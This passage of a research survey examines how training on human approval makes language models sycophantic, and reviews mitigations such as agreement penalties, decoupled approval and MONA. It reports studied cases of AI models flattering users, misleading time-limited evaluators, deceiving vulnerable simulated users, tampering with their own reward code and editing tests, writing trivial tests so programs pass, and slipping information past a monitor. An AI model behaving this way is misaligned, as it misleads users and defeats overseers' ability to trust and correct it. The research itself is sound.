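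A model can also become sycophantic from comparisons that don't seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They found that sycophantic agreement passed from a teacher model to its student through neutral data. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, although the same filtering worked for other unwanted behaviors. Careful rating would therefore remove one cause of flattery but not all of them.

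### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived a way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They require that the trained model agree with a false belief no more often than the base model did. Among all the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. The solution subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

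r_corrected = r − λA

This multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by e^(−βλ). To keep the rate of agreement where it was, the average weights of the two groups have to be equal:

e^(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀

Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

If the result is negative, λ is 0 because training would have reduced agreement anyway. In the muscle example, the formula gives λ = 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 40 percent. All agreeing answers lose the same amount, so training can still favor a clear correction over a confusing one. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing and doesn't reduce the original 40 percent.

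To apply the penalty, developers need the average weights of both groups, which change with the pressure. In the example of irresistible flattery, the correct λ is 0 at β = 0.5 and about 1.7 at β = 2. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also proposes a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. This prevents flattery from increasing on average, but it can still increase on some questions.

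They also need a detector for agreement. An answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out, and a model trained to score well may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Above all, someone has to know that the user is wrong. Developers can look up the answers to trivia questions, but nobody can look up whether the bakery owner's sales forecast is right. A rater who could see the mistake in the forecast might not have rewarded the praise.

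Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar penalty without checking for false beliefs. They trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations to give each answer a sycophancy score, then subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. They had a language model comment on 300 poems and measured how much warmer its comments were when the user claimed to like a poem rather than dislike it. As N increased to 32 in best-of-N selection, this difference grew under the original reward and shrank under the corrected one.

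### When the user is right

A penalty on all agreement also discourages the model from agreeing with users who are right. Suppose a user is right, the base model agrees 80 percent of the time, and the rewards are again 1 and 0.5. With β = 4, ordinary training raises agreement to 97 percent. A penalty of 0.5 keeps it at 80 percent, which removes the whole gain, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 35 percent.

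Shapira and colleagues avoid this drawback by penalizing only agreement with false beliefs, but that requires knowing which beliefs are false, and this knowledge is often missing. Other researchers have found similar drawbacks in practice. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which models answered 1,000 questions incorrectly and a hesitant user then suggested the correct answers. Training models to be skeptical of users could make them reject these suggestions. The paper's own method, which trains the model's reasoning, did better, with a Qwen model accepting 79.6 percent of the valid corrections.

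*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Yielding to unsupported pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network, so reducing one often reduces the other. A lower sycophancy score may therefore only mean that a model has become less likely to change its answers for any reason. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) recommends testing whether a model still changes its answers when it should, and includes questions where the user's suggestion would correct the model's mistake.

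One remedy is to reward attention to evidence separately. The training method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) penalizes agreement and rewards both resisting pressure and following the evidence in the prompt. If the bakery owner produced a signed catering contract that supported her forecast, an assistant trained this way would have a reason to accept the forecast.

Another approach penalizes a model for preferring an answer because it agrees with the user, but not for agreement itself. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a model's preference between two answers depended on an internal signal of sycophancy, and penalized that dependence during training. The model could still detect that an answer agreed with the user and prefer it on other grounds. In models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters,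 this reduced sycophancy and preserved general abilities without changing the preference data, while methods that changed only the data or the training loss failed. Training can also change how a model represents agreement internally, so they had to refit their detector afterwards to keep monitoring it.

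## What models did when trained or selected for approval

The bakery owner's ratings are made up, but since 2023 researchers have collected ratings from real people, and some have trained models on ratings to see what the models learned. The evidence is broadest for mild agreement with users, which also appeared in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Evidence that models learn to mislead evaluators or single out susceptible users comes from a few experiments, mostly with small models or simulated people.

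### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested five assistants that were current in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also often abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Newer models have replaced all five, but researchers still usually start with the paper's attempt to trace the behavior to human ratings.

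The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

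A second test used 266 common misconceptions. A model wrote 4,096 answers supporting each misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistake, and people who held the misconception themselves might have preferred the sycophantic answer more often. On the other hand, few everyday answers are as polished as the ones selected for this test.

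While Claude 2 was being trained with that reward model through reinforcement learning, it increasingly slanted its feedback toward the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, repeated mistakes became less common. This fits the theory that the outcome depends on which answers a model produces and which of them score highest.

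Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked in *From Preference Data to Personalization* whether raters had been rewarding flattery or only agreement with valid claims. They graded 41,783 interactions from three datasets, including the one the Anthropic researchers had used. A language model scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table compares the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected.

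| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers in the role of the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. Much of this preference was harmless. In HH-RLHF, the gap between "more" and "less" agreeable answers was 15.1 points when users made valid claims about their own actions or work, but only 3.4 points when they made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

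Chatbot Arena was worse, with a gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims. Its voters choose between answers in their own conversations, while the HH-RLHF workers only imagined being the user. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate answers to their own questions would reward more sycophancy, and the larger gap is consistent with that. But the two datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so those differences could explain the gap instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement could cause trouble, because a model trained on it may learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

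Some developers now use language models as judges in place of people, and the Meta researchers tested whether these judges would reward flattery too. They searched 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized the value than when they suppressed it. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The difference is small given that the 20 values were chosen to produce one, although a longer run or a larger model could give a different result.

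### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, a few days later, described several changes in the update, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

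User approval then influenced the decision to release the model. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Despite these reports, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

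This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it's weak evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update, or reports retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery would disappear.

As one remedy, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with flattery that users come to regret, but giving a model credit for later ratings can also reward manipulation, as it did in the bakery example. Whether that happens depends on how the developer turns long-term satisfaction into a reward, which OpenAI didn't describe.

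### Advice about conflicts with other people

Most early tests asked whether a model would agree with a false statement. But a model can also tell someone who asks for advice about a quarrel that they did the right thing, even if they made no claim that could be checked. Cheng, Lee and colleagues call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They put 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

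The headline result, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. People endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of the general advice queries. The paper's chart labels each model's bar with its difference from that baseline, and the average difference on these queries is 48. Read as percentage points, this puts the models at about 87 percent, whereas a rate 49 percent higher than the human one would be about 58 percent. The chart labels a second set of queries in the same way, and those labels can't be ratios because the human baseline is 0.

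The 87 percent figure leaves out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the user's action, and for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 advice queries produced an explicit verdict. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the human answers came from highly rated Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. These commenters and columnists may be franker than the friends someone would otherwise ask.

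The second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases. On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action 47 percent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dilemma where the Reddit community had judged the poster wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they talked with an AI for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing reply on a scale from 1 to 7.

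| Experiment | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willing to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would return for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

A warm, human tone did not significantly change how far the reply swayed people's judgment of the conflict. Participants rated the reply higher when they believed a person had written it, but those who thought an AI had written it were swayed just as much. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after an endorsing one.

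These participants rated the reply after it had changed how they saw the dispute. Someone who has just become more certain that they were right has more reason to think well of an adviser who said so. Researchers can't separate this effect from enjoyment of praise in the ratings, and a developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward both.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as endorsement, so the results don't show whether the endorsing reply made people more stubborn than they would have been without advice.

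In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with an AI while others got no advice. The AI was sycophantic, raising 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with the AI than if they did not. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82 percent had expected the AI to push people further apart.

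The likely reason is that the chats also contained useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, participants became more accurate, and opinions converged more when the AI gave more opposing arguments and facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users allow for the bias, as one might discount a reference letter. The bakery owner could discount the praise and still be worse off, because that wouldn't tell her about the rent deposit. Personal quarrels may also differ from investment tasks because the AI has less outside information to add.

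### How much agreement users want

The evidence suggests that people's approval of an assistant rises as it agrees with them more, up to a point, and then levels off or falls. If people instead always rated the more flattering assistant higher, competition for users would push every developer toward more flattery.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. In the first study, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions, and in the second, 198 people got feedback on their emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although its instructions told it to be respectful. But they didn't rate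 either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference.

The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between the four versions of the assistant. Participants who preferred the agreeable versions therefore gave up no quality that the grader could detect, at least in a short email to a customer service department. The accurate version led users to expand their drafts more than the mildly sycophantic version did, and it was more likely than the ordinary version to leave them less confident in their opinions.

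When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their AI to be more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation that users like best.

In a third experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked people which AI they wanted to talk to would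 therefore collect different data from one who asked which AI helped them most, even from the same people.

### Rates in current models

The models in the *Science* study are now old, and newer measurements don't give a single current rate. In the broadest comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic. The models' average sycophancy was close to that of the AI in their experiment, which clearly favored the user's side. This result doesn't support the fear that companies are competing to flatter users, but it also doesn't show much progress in reducing flattery.

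In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views on questions about language research 71.7 percent of the time. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this to 54.8 percent, and strongly sycophantic instructions raised it to 89.5 percent. On factual questions where a simulated user kept arguing for another answer, the model's accuracy was 59.6 percent by default, 81.9 percent with the accuracy instructions and 8.7 percent with the strongly sycophantic ones. A paragraph of instructions can evidently change the rate by more than most reported differences between models. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and larger ones may give in to users less often.

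Personal information in a conversation can also increase flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into undeserved agreement, each matched to an invented person. Across 14 models, putting that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that someone was a different person. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered it. OpenAI had reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Tests that start with an empty conversation may therefore underestimate how much models flatter regular users.

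Most tests send questions through a programming interface instead of the app that ordinary people use, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the two can give different rates of sycophancy. The paper also lists earlier findings, which range from models changing 58 percent of their answers under pressure to models matching the user's political views in more than 90 percent of cases, though these figures measure different things.

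Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, make this point about the whole field. Researchers use "sycophancy" for agreeing with a false claim, for excessive praise and for holding back criticism, and a model can resist one while doing another. Yang and colleagues needed three tests in a single paper, one for abandoning correct answers, one for echoing political opinions and one for protecting the user's self-image. The last test doesn't require a correct answer, so it is the closest of the three to the bakery owner's business plan and depends most on a judge's opinion.

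### Answers that convince without being correct

Besides flattering people by telling them what they already believe, a model can earn approval by making a wrong answer look right to someone who had no opinion beforehand. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences teaches models to do this. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each result was correct.

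After training, the models convinced evaluators more often without being correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators judged to be right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. The model trained on the reading questions had learned to support wrong answers with selective or made-up evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The model trained on programming wrote faulty programs that passed the simple checks evaluators tended to run, and its code was harder to read.

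If evaluators can't tell a sound argument from a plausible one in ten minutes, both get the same rating, and training favors whichever kind the model can produce more easily. The result also depends on the time limit, because evaluators with a whole afternoon would have caught more of the mistakes. Wen and colleagues made the task hard for the evaluators on purpose, to imitate a future in which AI systems do work that people struggle to check.

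For the bakery owner, a page of careful reasoning with an error in the middle is in some ways worse than a glowing review. She may know that assistants flatter people and so discount the praise, but she has no similar warning about the reasoning.

### Deceiving only the users it works on

In November 2024, about five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and several colleagues warned against training on signals such as thumbs-up ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval. For example, an assistant could get a good rating by telling the user that a failed booking had gone through.

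Most worryingly, even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

The objective didn't single out any kind of user, but a model's response depends on what the user writes. If trusting users rate a deceptive reply highly and skeptical users rate it poorly, training makes that reply more likely only when the user's writing suggests they are trusting. The same model can therefore deceive people who are lonely or easily led while being honest with the developer's testers.

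This makes the behavior hard to find. A developer who read 30 conversations at random would have about a 55 percent chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2 percent of users. An average satisfaction score wouldn't help, since the manipulated users are satisfied. Williams and Carroll tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

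The researchers invented the vulnerable users and designed them to reward manipulation. The experiment therefore shows what training does when manipulation can win good feedback, but not how often real people give such feedback. OpenAI's experience partly answered that question a few months later, when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users did seem to favor agreeable replies. OpenAI reported no similar targeting of vulnerable users, but the tests it described probably wouldn't have detected it.

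### From flattery to tampering

Flattering a user and altering one's own reward both earn a score that the work didn't deserve. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learned to flatter users would go on to alter its own reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks where it could cheat in increasingly serious ways. The early tasks rewarded it for matching a user's politics and for overpraising a poem. In a later one, it could mark checklist items as done when they weren't. They then gave it a task it hadn't been trained on, with access to the code that calculated its reward.

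The trained model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of these cases, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the tampering. A comparison model that hadn't gone through the training series never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop flattering users made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The rate is low, and the researchers had built tasks where cheating was unusually easy. The series also included the checklist, which is already a mild form of tampering, so the result doesn't show that flattery alone would lead a model to rewrite its reward. But a model that has learned to earn undeserved scores can go on to cheat in a way it wasn't trained to. In November 2025, other researchers at Anthropic reported a similar spread of bad behavior that began with cheating on programming tests and involved no flattery.

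### Which approval the experiments used

Christiano's agent is supposed to maximize considered approval, but none of these experiments trained a model on it. The table shows whose judgment they used instead.

| Work | Who gave the ratings | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* | Crowdworkers without fact-checking tools, and a reward model | Received, and an estimate of it |
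| OpenAI | ChatGPT users pressing a button or trying a new version | Received |
| Cheng and colleagues | Participants who had just read a reply or finished a chat | Received, after the reply had influenced them |
| Naveed and Fain | Participants who had just used the assistant | Received |
| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* | Reward models in training, then people with 3 to 10 minutes | An estimate of received approval, then received |
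| Williams and Carroll | Simulated users | Simulated received approval |
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Scores built into each task | None from a person |

The crowdworkers' ratings of answers about misconceptions come closest to predicted approval, because the crowdworkers rated each answer before anyone had acted on it and had no stake in the belief. They still sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer, as one would expect if they, like the bakery owner with her budget, didn't know the truth either.

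Two of the papers also tried a perfectly informed judge, a rough substitute for considered approval on questions that have a correct answer. In the misconceptions test, the Anthropic researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers, from which a judge picked one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time. With a judge that always preferred the truth, the figure fell to about 25 percent. It didn't fall further because, for some misconceptions, none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user.

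Wen and colleagues also trained for correctness, rewarding the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Both became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model's reward did not depend on its explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked its answers as uncertain. An agent that aimed for the approval people would give after careful thought could likewise get lower immediate ratings than one that flattered them. But correctness is an imperfect substitute for that kind of approval, because an overseer who thought at length would probably also want an explanation she could follow.

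A trial registered in 2026 should measure the difference between quick and informed ratings more directly. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) plan to randomly vary whether an AI's answer is correct and whether it agrees with the participant. Some participants will rate the answer before learning the truth, as raters usually do in practice, and others will rate it afterward. If the second group gives much less credit for agreement when the answer is wrong, then much of the reward for flattery comes from raters not knowing the truth. If the two groups' ratings hardly differ, people like being agreed with even when they know they were mistaken, and better information alone won't stop them from rewarding flattery.

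## Training one step at a time and separating judged from executed actions

Two training methods from DeepMind, decoupled approval and MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), remove part of the reward for influencing the overseer. Decoupled approval separates the action a model carries out from the one it learns from, while MONA gives an action no credit for later ratings. Both apply Demski's idea that overseers should judge a plan before the plan has changed them. The methods work against tampering and slow manipulation but do little about flattery, which needs only one action and one rating.

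### Rating one action while taking another

An action can't tamper with its own rating if a person rates a description of it first, but the agent would then have to wait for a person at every step. Uesato and colleagues get a similar effect without the wait. In each state s, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out the action a and asks for a rating of the other, called the query k. Then it updates its policy using only the query:

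θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α for the update size, and d for the recorded rating of k. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely, so a higher rating moves the policy further toward k.

Suppose the action a has tampered with the ratings and adds an amount c to whatever the agent records next. The recorded rating is then δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the person's true rating of the query. The average update is

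E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last two factors separate because c depends on a, and the agent chose k independently of a. The final factor is the sum over all actions of π · (∇π / π), which equals the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0. The corruption therefore has no effect on average, and the agent learns what it would have learned from honest ratings. In ordinary training k and a are the same action, so the action that caused the corruption also gets the credit for it.

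For example, suppose the bakery assistant can either check the owner's accounts, which she rates 7, or edit the ratings file, which she rates 1. Editing the file adds 8 points to the next rating. In ordinary training, checking the accounts gets a 7 and editing the file gets a 9, so the assistant learns to edit. Now suppose training uses decoupled approval and the assistant starts out editing a quarter of the time. The edits add 2 points to the recorded rating on average, whichever action the query is about, so checking the accounts averages 9 and editing averages 3. The gap is still 6 points, however often the assistant edits the file.

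The proof covers only the average update. In some rounds the assistant will edit the file and also ask about editing it, and that update will push the assistant the wrong way. The proof also assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every query. No method could learn under every kind of corruption, since a file that always recorded a 10 would contain no information about what the owner wanted.

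### Apples and a scoreboard made of blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D environment where the agent could physically interfere with its feedback. In the Unlock Door task, the agent earned 1 point for each small apple and 10 for a large apple behind a door, which opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small apples first. The distance between two blocks on the floor represented the feedback, so the agent could change the number it would learn from by pushing or throwing a block.

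The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return is the agent's true score. They tried approval with two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
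| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate and nearly as high a return.

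Much of the improvement came before decoupling. The ordinary approval agents were already myopic, and they threw a block only when they came across one on the way to the apples. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. But the standard agent learned from rewards instead of approval, so comparing the approval agents with its 78 percent doesn't isolate the effect of myopia. The researchers also warned that myopia may help less in other tasks, especially where a single action can start a long chain of events.

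The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. Decoupled approval doesn't need a detector, because it removes the reward for tampering whether or not anyone notices.

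The approval in these experiments came from a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards. A human overseer would have a harder job, because she would often have to rate actions that were never taken and imagine their results. The agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Each result is an average of only two runs.

Two algorithms can learn different behavior from the same ratings. The Q-learning version needs an extra correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12 to 19 percent, and Uesato and colleagues describe a case where the uncorrected algorithm settles on tampering permanently.

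### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Decoupled approval as Uesato and colleagues use it is already myopic, since the overseer's rating is supposed to take an action's long-term effects into account. MONA is built around this feature and drops the separate query. An ordinary agent in state sᵢ is trained to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

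A MONA agent is trained to maximize

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. In the earlier lease example, turning down the first offer earns nothing that day, so rᴵ is 0, but the owner can make rᴬ high if she sees why refusing would help. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish foresight that comes from the reward from foresight that comes from optimization. A MONA agent gets all its foresight from the reward, so training encourages only plans that make sense to the overseer.

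MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. For example, an agent could persuade the bakery owner that forecasts don't matter, then hand her a shallow review. MONA counts next month's high rating only toward the shallow review and rewards the persuasion only according to its own rating.

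Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this requires a path of arrows from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the agent's score. An ordinary agent's action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one only on the immediate state, reward and approval, because later states and rewards aren't on any path to its score.

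The theorem is about what training rewards, which may differ from what a trained model does. The agent also still has an incentive to influence rᴬ, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In their most realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass. Then it wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't include checking whether they covered the whole problem. A developer might end up with a similar setup if nobody could check the programs directly and the model had to help define success.

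Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also trained the model's test-writing. The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. Suppose trivial tests lose 0.3 points for quality but let the program pass all of them instead of 60 percent. Ordinary training counts this as a loss of 0.03 and a gain of 0.4, so it favors trivial tests. MONA counts only the loss when it trains the test-writing step.

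The researchers trained ten models with each method. Both groups improved over the first 300 to 400 training steps. After about 500, the models with ordinary training were typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a program that sorts a list, each test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, their programs often returned a fixed value. These models passed their own tests but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests and higher on the ones held back.

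Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they were correct and easy to write. Lindner said the scoring model probably gave thorough tests somewhat higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought a human rater would also prefer thorough tests, because ten identical tests look odd even to someone who can't explain the trick. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for cheating later, and a slight scoring advantage for thorough tests may have kept the model from writing trivial ones.

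The model could also cheat in a single step, and sometimes did, by writing a program that checked for each test and returned the expected answer. MONA does not protect against this, but the penalty for long code discouraged it. The researchers had also told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve. They believe this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

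The second experiment used a game on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. It would earn 0.94 for an intended solution that took 6 moves and 1.84 for a cheat that took 16.

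The researchers based approval on how well each position would turn out for an agent that pushed in only one box. With this approval, an agent that optimized one move at a time learned the intended behavior, while agents that optimized over longer horizons learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably, but some horizons still gave good performance without cheating. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps its worst trick takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

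*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from the data the DeepMind team released for a neural-network version of the game. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of games and did as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never cheated and did as intended in 99.9 percent.

A third experiment, on loan applications, had the same result. Ordinary training taught a language model to slip forbidden information past a monitor, but training with MONA did not.

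### When approval depends on outcomes

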